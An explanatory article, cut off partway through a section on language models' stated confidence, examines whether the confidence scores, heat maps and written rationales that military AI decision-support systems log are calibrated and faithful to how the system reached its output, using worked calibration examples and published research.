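# Do the confidence scores and feature-attribution logs of military AI systems show how the system reached its output?

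## What does a military AI system record, and what would make the record faithful?

Armed forces use software called decision-support systems to sort through satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence, and to give people assessments or recommendations based on it. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system leaves the decision, such as whether to attack a target, to a person. Many of these systems now contain machine-learning models, which derive their behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by engineers, as older software did.

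A machine-learning model can attach a confidence score to each output, a number meant to be the probability that the output is correct. A feature-attribution method may add a list or map that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Some systems also include a language model, a program that generates text, which can write out reasons for the output. If the operator stores all this with the input, it forms an audit log, which a commander, lawyer or investigator can open later to find out how the system reached a recommendation.

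A military AI system's log may not show how the system reached its output. Software can produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but doesn't match how often the system is right. It can also highlight a patch of an image that looks like the cause of the output but had no effect on it. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on civilian models, because armed forces keep the details of their own systems classified.

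### What military systems display

Computer support for military decisions is much older than AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed. A log of the fuel, speed and formula fully explains that program's output, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow, even for people who can inspect every step.

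Targeting has stages such as identifying, tracking, vetting and approving a target, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that software can assist at each of them. One program may pick out vehicles in satellite images, another may match voices in intercepted calls, and a third may estimate what a given bomb would do to nearby buildings. A recommendation that reaches a commander can therefore rest on the outputs of several models, each with its own errors, and a single final score does not show which models it came from.

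Maven is the best-known American system. Official sources confirm that Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply image recognition to drone video, and that the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, now puts intelligence from many sources on one map. Katrina Manson, writing for Bloomberg in February 2024, described screens on which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or places that troops must not strike. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, cites reports that Maven also includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. If so, the system has a component that could write reasons to accompany a detection. Public sources do not establish whether a Maven detection carries a confidence score or a heat map, how the software would compute them, or what it stores afterwards.

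The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system, is testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Abraham's sources also described a check of several hundred people the system had marked, which found about 90% of the markings correct. That figure, if accurate, is a hit rate for one group. It doesn't show whether people rated 95 were militants more often than people rated 75, or which facts about a person produced the rating. Neither the ratings nor the sample is public.

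In the absence of documents, writers on the subject use invented examples. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a ranked list of targets in which each entry comes with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of collateral damage. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an openly fictional story, software rates a man named Christo seven out of ten for belonging to the enemy force, and the threshold is seven. The log lists the inputs to the rating: social media posts, contacts with enemy personnel and journeys near a base. The story mentions no weights, so its analyst, who has three minutes, cannot tell which of these items raised the rating from six to seven. Both examples illustrate what a log might contain, but neither is evidence about a real one. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders often cannot establish which technologies a given system contains, or what part the software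 played in a particular use of force.

### An invented log entry

In the running example, which is also invented, a classifier (a model that assigns labels) has processed a satellite image with a vehicle in it. The audit log contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | One satellite image, with time and place |
| Label and confidence score | Mobile launcher, 0.91 |
| Heat map | Brightest over a long tube on the bed of the vehicle |
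| Written reason | "Long wheeled chassis carrying a tube, consistent with a mobile launcher." |

Three different programs produced the parts of this entry, although an analyst reads it as one statement of how sure the system is (91%), which part of the image it used (the tube), and why it chose the label. The classifier computed the label and the score. A separate attribution program, run on the classifier afterwards, drew the heat map. A language model wrote the sentence from the image and the label, with no access to the inside of the classifier. The heat map and the sentence are both post-hoc explanations, meaning that a program produced them after or apart from the computation that produced the output. A post-hoc explanation can be right, but somebody has to check that separately.

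### From pixels to a label

To the classifier, an image is a grid of numbers, each the brightness of one pixel. A neural network, the kind of model in most image classifiers, passes these numbers through a series of layers. In a simple layer, every unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and hands on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

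$$a = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the constants and $a$ is the list of results, called activations. The next layer takes these activations as its own $x$. Engineers set the weights in training by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network tends to produce the right labels. After training, the weights stay the same for every image, and the network computes new activations for each one.

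The last layer yields one number for each possible label. Suppose the classifier has only three labels, and that for the vehicle in the log the numbers are 4.0 for "mobile launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0 for "no vehicle". The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With $z_k$ for the number that belongs to label $k$,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad p_{\text{launcher}} = \frac{54.6}{54.6 + 4.5 + 1.0} \approx 0.91.$$

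The 0.91 in the log is this number. The division gives it the form of a probability, but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that 91 of every 100 images with that score contain launchers.

In principle, an engineer with full access could record the whole computation by storing every weight and activation. That record would contain millions or billions of numbers, and nobody could work out why the system produced its output by reading them. A heat map or a written explanation is a short summary of those numbers and, like any summary, can be wrong about what influenced the output.

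Testing whether a heat map is faithful requires an intervention, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. If the heat map highlights the tube in an image that the classifier scored 0.91 for "mobile launcher", a tester might paint over the tube with the colour of the surrounding ground and run the image through the classifier again. If the score drops to 0.30, the output depended on the tube. If it drops only to 0.90, the heat map highlights something that made almost no difference. One such test is rarely conclusive, because the painted image may be unlike anything in the training data and the score may change for that reason alone.

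Engineers can also change an activation inside the network to test whether it affects the label. They replace it with another value, such as the one it took on an image of empty ground, and run the remaining layers. Observing the activation is not enough, because it may rise whenever a launcher is in view and still have no influence on the label, just as a speedometer needle rises with a car's speed but does not propel it.

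### Calibration, faithfulness and plausibility

The classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are correct. Of all the vehicles it labels with a score of about 0.91, about 91% should be what the label says. To measure this, testers need many outputs for which they know the true answer, and the result holds for conditions like those of the test. A single log entry cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself, just as one rainy day cannot refute a forecast of a 20% chance of rain.

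Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's output. A single log entry can be unfaithful, as when a heat map highlights the tube but something else determined the label. Interventions are the natural test. A bare score explains nothing, so the corresponding question is whether it comes from the computation that chose the label.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Researchers measure it by showing explanations to people, and they don't need access to the model. The sentence about the chassis and the tube is highly plausible because a trained analyst might have written it.

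A log entry can have one of these properties without having the others. The table below shows this with different versions of the entry, and the percentages are again made up.

| What lies behind the log entry | Calibrated? | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor prints 0.91 on every launcher label, because 91% of launcher labels were right in trials | Yes | No | Yes |
| The score comes from the last layer, but only 70% of labels with that score are right | No | Yes | Yes |
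| The score comes from the last layer and 91% are right; the heat map marks gravel beside the vehicle, and painting out the gravel changes the label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only 70% are right; the heat map marks the tube, and painting out the tube changes nothing | No | No | Yes |

The vendor's fixed 0.91 is accurate as an average, but it would be the same for a sharp image and for one half hidden by cloud, so it carries no information about how the classifier processed this vehicle. An investigator who reads it as the system's certainty about this case has misunderstood where it came from. The score from the last layer comes from the computation that produced this label and changes with the image, but a commander who acts on every such score of 0.91 will be wrong three times in ten when expecting to be wrong once in eleven.

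An attribution map that highlights the gravel under a launcher may be faithful even though it looks wrong to a reader. If the training images happened to show launchers on gravel and lorries on asphalt, the model may have learned to rely more on the ground than on the vehicle. A map that reveals this is more useful to an investigator than one that neatly outlines the launch tube. A designer who improves explanations by asking users which ones they like would tend to reject the map that highlights the gravel.

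Faithfulness also differs from truth about the world. Suppose the label did depend on the tube, but the tube was a drainpipe on a builder's lorry. The heat map is then faithful even though the label is false. Now suppose the vehicle was a launcher with a launch tube, but the label depended on the gravel. The written reason is then true of the vehicle but wrong about how the classifier reached its label. The language model could hardly have done better, since it described the picture without access to the classifier's activations.

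After a mistaken strike, investigators will want to know both what the vehicle was and what made the model label it as it did. Photographs or a visit to the site can establish the first, but only work on the model can establish the second, which determines what has to be fixed. If the model was responding to the gravel, the error will recur wherever a lorry parks on gravel. If it was responding to the tube, people who transport pipes are at risk.

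### What the official rules require

Governments have been asking for traceable or explainable military AI since at least 2019. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) compares nine sets of principles dating from 2019 to 2025, including those of France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and NATO. Eight of the nine include traceability, explainability or understanding. Goussac and Boulanin interpret this principle as covering transparent development methods, auditable design procedures, documentation and user training. A supplier could provide all of that and still not know why the classifier labelled a particular vehicle a launcher. Goussac and Boulanin consider how to turn such goals into measurable requirements an unsolved problem, and they recommend that states publish specifications for suppliers, including acceptable error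 rates and confidence thresholds.

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is "traceable". Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to conform to these principles. The directive was written for weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside it, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. The classifier in the running example would be subject to the general principles of 2020 but not to the directive's more detailed rules.

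US policy has been in flux since 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose content is certain. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not use the words "traceable" or "explainable". The nearest equivalent is controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An operator can do that by watching results, without any explanation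 of them. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120 days, at "appropriate classification levels", so they could include a test of explanations that the public does not know about.

Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the military to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The House version was less specific, and in the summer Liang thought the path to final passage uncertain. For the aircraft-range program, "logic" clearly means the formula. For a neural network, it could mean the weights and activations, which nobody can read, or the heat map and the sentence, which may be unfaithful. Liang's summary of the draft includes criteria for testing whether systems work as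 anticipated, but none for testing whether a record of their logic is accurate.

The United Kingdom has had a directive on dependable AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, since November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes it as the standard under which British forces operate. According to Goussac and Boulanin, it makes "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices mandatory for every defence project that includes AI, and each military command has appointed a senior officer to oversee them. They mention no test of faithfulness. They say the AI Model Arena, a British pilot scheme of November 2025, evaluates models for performance, reliability, robustness and security, but they do not mention the quality of explanations.

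*Pathways to Action* is the least binding of these texts but the closest to the subject. It was produced in A Coruña in February 2026 by REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain, and it explicitly covers decision-support systems. It recommends that states maintain audit trails and documentation "to strengthen traceability, explainability and oversight", and it suggests digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations after an operation. It also supports research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 40 of the 85 states that attended endorsed the document, and that neither the United States nor China did. The recommendation rests on the assumption that an audit trail makes a system more explainable. That holds if the records are faithful, but the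 document provides no way to tell whether they are.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could buy only systems that produce "faithful and human-readable reasoning traces", and that suppliers should declare the limits of what can be interpreted. They don't define "faithful" or suggest a way to test for it, and their proposal has no official force. Judging by the public wording and published descriptions of the rules, an armed force could meet its obligations by storing the full launcher entry, including the heat map and sentence, without anyone ever painting out the tube and running the image again to see whether the output changes.

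## Does a classifier's confidence score match how often it is right?

The 0.91 in the launcher entry came from the softmax function, and, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out, nothing guarantees that scores of this kind are calibrated. They can match the results on the images in a test and still be wrong for the images the system meets later. (A language model that writes "90% sure" produces its number by another route, as text.)

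### From logits to the number on the screen

Take a second vehicle, whose logits (the numbers from the classifier's last layer) are 4 for "mobile launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "no vehicle". The softmax gives

$$p_{\text{launcher}} = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{54.60}{54.60+2.72+1.00} \approx 0.94.$$

The score depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of −4, −7 and −8 would also give 0.94, because subtracting 8 from every logit divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The score therefore measures how well a label fits relative to the other labels. The overall level of the logits might show that none of the labels fits the image well, but that level cancels out when the score is calculated.

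Engineers often adjust the result before anyone sees it. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0:

$$p_{\text{launcher}} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0.5}+e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+1.65+1.00} \approx 0.74.$$

The label is still "mobile launcher", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the label. Engineers like this property because they can correct the scores without affecting accuracy. The network's activations for this vehicle are the same whether the reported score is 0.94 or 0.74, and the temperature of 2 came from other images.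 An investigator who finds 0.74 in the log may therefore have a better estimate of how often such labels are right, but knows no more about why the classifier chose this one.

To find the temperature, engineers collect a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. They then search for the $T$ that minimises

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i),$$

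where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its true label and $p_T$ the score after division by $T$. Confident errors cost the most: a true label with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. If the classifier is often wrong at high scores, the search ends at a temperature above 1, which lowers them. Mattei and Loureiro point out a trap here. If the classifier makes no mistake on the calibration set, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every top score to 1. This can easily happen when the calibration set is too small, and an armed force that has only a few dozen confirmed images of a rare launcher could be in exactly that position.

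### Comparing scores with results

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the outputs into groups with similar scores, called bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share that were right and $\text{conf}$ the average score. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 detections and two bins are enough:

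| Detections | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.65 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the scores are off by eight percentage points on average. They are too high in both bins, so the classifier is overconfident.

A low ECE can hide large errors in the scores, because overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others in the same bin. Suppose 400 of the 600 high-scoring detections came from clear images, with 380 right, and 200 came from hazy ones, with 130 right. An engineer who lowers all 600 scores to 0.85 makes the bin's average score match its accuracy. But the classifier is right 95% of the time on the clear images and 65% of the time on the hazy ones, so 0.85 is too low for the clear images and too high for the hazy ones.

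An analyst looking at one hazy image therefore learns little from hearing that the system is calibrated. Calibration describes a group of cases, so no calibration test can certify the score of a single detection. Every detection also belongs to many groups, such as detections with scores near 0.85, detections in haze, and detections from tonight's flight. The scores may match how often the system is right in one group and be far off in another.

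A program can be perfectly calibrated without using the image. Of the 1,000 detections, 750 were right, so a program that printed 0.75 next to every one would have an ECE of zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) describes such predictions, which always return the base rate, as perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The vendor who printed 0.91 on every launcher label had built a program of this kind.

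The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant 0.75 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The original scores have an AUROC of about 0.66, assuming every detection in the table has the average score of its bin. A buyer who compared the two programs by ECE alone would still prefer the one with the constant score, even though it ignores the image.

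The Brier score is a measure that rewards both calibration and discrimination. In its simplest form it is the average squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Other versions sum the squared differences over all possible labels. Lower is better. The constant 0.75 gets 0.1875 and the original scores 0.1795, so the useless program now loses, though narrowly. Ovadia and colleagues give the standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts, and for the original scores it works out as

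$$0.1795 = \underbrace{0.1875}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{0.0150}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.0070}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right labels. Resolution is what the classifier gains by giving different scores to groups that differ in accuracy. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Correcting the two scores to 0.85 and 0.60 removes the reliability penalty of 0.0070 but leaves resolution at 0.0150. Increasing resolution requires a better classifier or better images.

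All these measures need true labels, which people supply. When annotators disagree about an image, most datasets keep the majority answer and treat it as certain. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared the usual temperature with one chosen to match the full spread of human answers, using small photographs that had each been labelled by about 51 people. The temperature that matched the human answers was about 1.3 times as high, but the Brier scores differed by only 0.002 to 0.003. For pairs of sentences whose relation people often dispute, the Brier scores differed by 0.045 to 0.134. Image analysts may agree much less often about a vehicle under a net than most people do about whether a photograph shows a cat or a ship. If so, testing against majority labels would make the classifier look better calibrated than it is.

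### Scores on familiar images

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) contradicted researchers' long-held assumption that neural networks had reasonable confidence scores. The paper compared LeNet, a small network of an older design, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average score was close to its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its scores were far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores using a single number found in a fraction of a second, reduced the ECE to 1.26%.

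Guo and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. After a network labels nearly all the training images correctly, it can keep reducing its training loss by making its scores more extreme. In one of their runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar decline. Calibration was best early in training and then worsened, while accuracy improved only slightly. A 50-layer network had an ECE of 9.19% after ordinary training on CIFAR-100.

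Newer designs can instead give scores that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six kinds of network on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was right 86.2% of the time, but its scores were too low, with an ECE of 0.094. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. So a reader who knows only that a raw score in a log came from a neural network cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

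Engineers can usually reduce the average error in confidence scores to a couple of percentage points on images like those in the calibration set. Guo and colleagues state that the training, calibration and test images must all come from the same distribution, which an armed force cannot arrange for an adversary's territory.

### What changes between the test and the field

Distribution shift is any difference between the data engineers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection, lists several sources. Differences in sensors, lighting and weather change how objects look. The surroundings, the size of objects in the image and how much of them is visible also change. Some classes become more or less common, and new classes appear that were not in the training data.

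A new camera, a dust storm or a move from desert to forest produces images on which nobody has checked the classifier's scores, though the scores may still be calibrated. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition for calibration to carry over when the images change but the relation between image and true label stays the same. Among the images that receive a given score, the average true probability of the label must be the same under the new conditions as under the old. A classifier that handles morning and evening shadows equally well could stay calibrated from one to the other, but the condition fails if evening shadows make lorries look like launchers. Checking the condition directly requires true labels for the new images. Dong and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities with an extra output layer trained on the old data, and these estimates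 may be wrong for the new images that differ most from the old ones.

A classifier can give a high score to an object it has no label for. The launcher classifier has three labels, and the softmax divides a total of 1 among them whatever the image contains. A combine harvester with a long unloading pipe will therefore get a score for "mobile launcher", and nothing in the formula keeps that score low. Ovadia and colleagues showed letters to networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. No answer could be right, yet most of the methods they tested gave high scores. Temperature scaling can lower such scores along with all the others, but the classifier still has no label for "something else".

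**Prevalence.** Scores can also go wrong when nothing looks different. Suppose that testers calibrated the classifier on a set of candidates of which half were launchers, and that 90% of the candidates with a score of 0.90 really were launchers. The same classifier now searches a district where only 2% of candidates are launchers. Launchers look as they did in the test, and so does everything else. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a candidate with that score shrink in proportion to the odds of a launcher in general:

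$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.50/0.50} \approx 0.184, \qquad p' \approx 0.155.$$

Counting the objects gives the same answer. Of 10,000 candidates in the district, 200 are launchers and 9,800 are not. In the test, a score of 0.90 was nine times as common among launchers as among other objects, so suppose 9% of launchers and 1% of other objects receive it. That gives 18 launchers and 98 other objects. Although the screen shows 0.90 for all 116, only 15.5% of them are launchers, and an analyst who treats each one as a launcher will be wrong about the other 98.

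An engineer who knew the new prevalence could apply the formula and correct every score. The candidates would stay in the same order, so the classifier would be as good as before at picking out the most likely ones. But the correction depends heavily on the prevalence, which nobody knows before the search. If 10% of candidates are launchers rather than 2%, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.155. The problem is most serious for systems that screen nearly everyone or everything in an area, as Lavender did according to Abraham's sources, because most people in any population are not militants. A calibration test on a sample with many known militants would be a poor guide to how often the scores are right in such a search.

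### Measurements under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They trained networks on two sets of photographs and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the raw scores had an ECE above 0.127 for half of the distorted versions and above 0.288 for a quarter. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 0.049 and 0.180. It worked well for mild distortions, but the ECE rose steeply as they grew stronger. An ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained networks, did best on these images, with figures of 0.037 and 0.110.

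Later results on satellite and aerial images are closer to the launcher example and show worse calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of activations. A small final layer then computes the label from those activations. Some encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. On clean images from two colour datasets without extra spectral bands, both groups had an ECE of about 0.02. With simulated cloud at the third level of severity, the ECE was 0.25 for the encoders trained on ordinary photographs and 0.44 for those trained on satellite or aerial images.

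The specialist encoders did worse partly because their activations changed less when cloud covered the scene. The activations lost just as much of the information needed for the label but still looked normal, so the final layer kept giving high scores. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the damage. One reason may be that Lehmann and colleagues left the encoder unchanged throughout, so every member of an ensemble would have started from the same misleading activations. Replacing the usual final layer with a Gaussian-process layer, a type of statistical model, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

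Buyers could hardly have learned from the literature whether a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers that presented models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration measure. Where the papers used the word "calibration", they were referring to the sensor.

In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured calibration under artificial and natural shifts. The table shows their results, in per cent, for networks with ordinary training.

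| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs, 10 classes | 74.05 | 23.51 | 17.16 |
| Distorted photographs, 100 classes | 48.44 | 41.21 | 13.31 |
| Distorted photographs, 200 classes | 24.27 | 25.83 | 36.23 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 86.83 | 12.23 | 6.18 |
| Wild animals at other camera sites | 77.51 | 14.99 | 3.61 |
| Satellite images, shift between regions | 52.31 | 41.94 | 5.70 |

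The satellite row is the closest match to a military system that moves from one theatre to another. The network was right about half the time, with an ECE of nearly 42%. If its scores were too high throughout, as is typical under shift, they averaged about 0.94. Temperature scaling removed most of that error, which is good evidence that recalibration can sometimes still work after a real change of region. However, it made the scores for the 200-class photographs worse, and an engineer could not have told from the method itself which result to expect. Zhang and colleagues also filtered fine detail out of some of the training images so that the network would rely more on shapes. This cut the ECE on the ten-class photographs from 23.51% to 9.02%, which is still far above the level that engineers reach on familiar images.

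The strongest evidence that calibration can improve under shift comes from Hekler and colleagues. The newer networks in their study gave scores that were too low on familiar photographs. On a second collection of photographs, gathered later to imitate ImageNet, the expected calibration error of these networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift raises scores relative to accuracy, which brings underconfident networks closer to the right level and moves overconfident ones further from it.

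This benefit depends on two errors cancelling out, so an engineer who corrects the first exposes the second. Hekler and colleagues saw this happen when they recalibrated the newer networks. For one of them, EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of distortion and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with the unscaled scores. The newer designs' advantage also did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where both older and newer convolutional networks had better-calibrated scores than transformers. Lehmann and colleagues' satellite results also suggest that what holds for web photographs may not hold for specialised images.

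A buyer also cannot pick the best recalibration method in advance by testing on familiar data. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods on eight medical models that process images and text, once on familiar data and once on data from elsewhere. For images of the retina, the two rankings were unrelated or negatively correlated for most models.

All of these classifiers are civilian. Public sources do not give the expected calibration error (ECE) of any fielded targeting system, and a military supplier may have better data and more careful tests. But the causes of these failures also apply to military systems. Softmax, calibration sets and Bayes' rule work the same way in them, and weather, new equipment and deliberate camouflage make distribution shift more likely in war than in a hospital. A force could check whether its scores match its accuracy by confirming the identity of a random sample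 of new detections. The objects it strikes are not a random sample, because it chose them for their high scores.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. It has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any classifier, however poor its scores.

In the simplest version, engineers take $n$ labelled images that the classifier did not train on. They compute 1 minus the true label's score for each image, sort these values from smallest to largest, and choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$. The cut-off $q$ is the value in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score of at least $1-q$.

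With 999 images and a tolerated error rate of 10%, $q$ is the 900th value. Suppose it is 0.96, so that every label with a score of at least 0.04 enters the set. The vehicle with logits 4, 1 and 0 has scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Its set is therefore "mobile launcher" and "lorry", and an analyst who would have seen a confident 0.94 now sees that the system has not ruled out a lorry. The guarantee is

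$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new image, $Y_{n+1}$ its true label and $C$ the set. In words, the set will include the truth at least 90% of the time.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image are as likely to have arrived in one order as in any other. The new image's value is equally likely to fall anywhere among the sorted ones only if this assumption holds. If the calibration images date from summer and the new one from winter, or if half of the calibration images show launchers and 2% of the new ones do, the assumption fails and the 90% is no longer guaranteed. Temperature scaling needs much the same condition.

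Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. If 2% of images show launchers, a system could omit the true label from the set for every launcher and still include it for 98% of images. Engineers can prevent this by computing a separate cut-off for each label, if they have enough confirmed examples of each. Like a score, a set does not show which part of the image led the classifier to it.

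### From a score to a yes or no

Many users never see a score or a set, because the software compares the score with a threshold and passes on only the result. With a threshold of 0.70, vehicles scored 0.71 and 0.99 are both shown as "launcher", while one scored 0.69 does not appear. The user cannot tell how far each score was from the threshold. In Airwars' fictional story, Christo's rating of seven only just reached the threshold, and a log that recorded only "yes" would look the same for him as for a man rated ten.

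In a 2026 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bruun and Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute list design choices by companies that affect whether a force can comply with the laws of war. One is the decision threshold, which they define as the point at which a system classifies something positively as a target. Setting the threshold means deciding how many mistakes to accept in order to find more targets. That is a military and legal judgement, but the commander may receive the threshold as a default setting.

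The right threshold also depends on calibration. Suppose a commander wants to see only candidates that have at least a 90% chance of being launchers. If half of all candidates are launchers, as in the test, the threshold should be 0.90. If only 2% are, the formula for prevalence gives a threshold of about 0.998. In that case, if the supplier set the threshold at 0.90 using the test data, the system will let through candidates that fall below the commander's 90% minimum, and the log will record that they passed.

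A threshold can also be a safety measure if the system withholds any answer that scores below it and refers the case to a person. This catches errors only if wrong labels get low scores. Lehmann and colleagues tested such a threshold under their heaviest simulated cloud, where average accuracy fell to 0.15. Scores stayed high, so the classifiers still gave an answer for nearly every image.

A detector, which has to find objects as well as name them, can also fail silently. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues set a detector's thresholds on street scenes like those in its training data, then ran it on scenes from a different collection. Most of its errors on the new scenes were missed objects. No threshold set on the old data can guarantee a miss rate on the new data, and recalibrating the scores of the detected objects doesn't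 recover the missed ones. If the software logs only detections that pass the threshold, a school bus that scored 0.69 as a civilian vehicle, just below the threshold, leaves no entry. An investigator would have to rerun the original image to find that score.

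## What does a language model's stated confidence measure?

When an analyst asks a language model how sure it is, it may reply "90%", generating those digits the same way it generates the rest of its text. Unlike the classifier's 0.91, they do not come from a formula that divides probability among a fixed set of labels. The model could be doing little more than reproducing a common phrase from its training text, in which people often say they are 90% sure. The number could also depend on something the model computed about its own answer. Experiments from 2026 found such a computation in several models, but the resulting number can still be a poor guide to accuracy.

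### Three numbers for the same answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and picks the next token. Suppose an analyst describes the vehicle from the running example and the model answers "mobile launcher", using two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The whole answer then has a token probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Products like this shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms instead:

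$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

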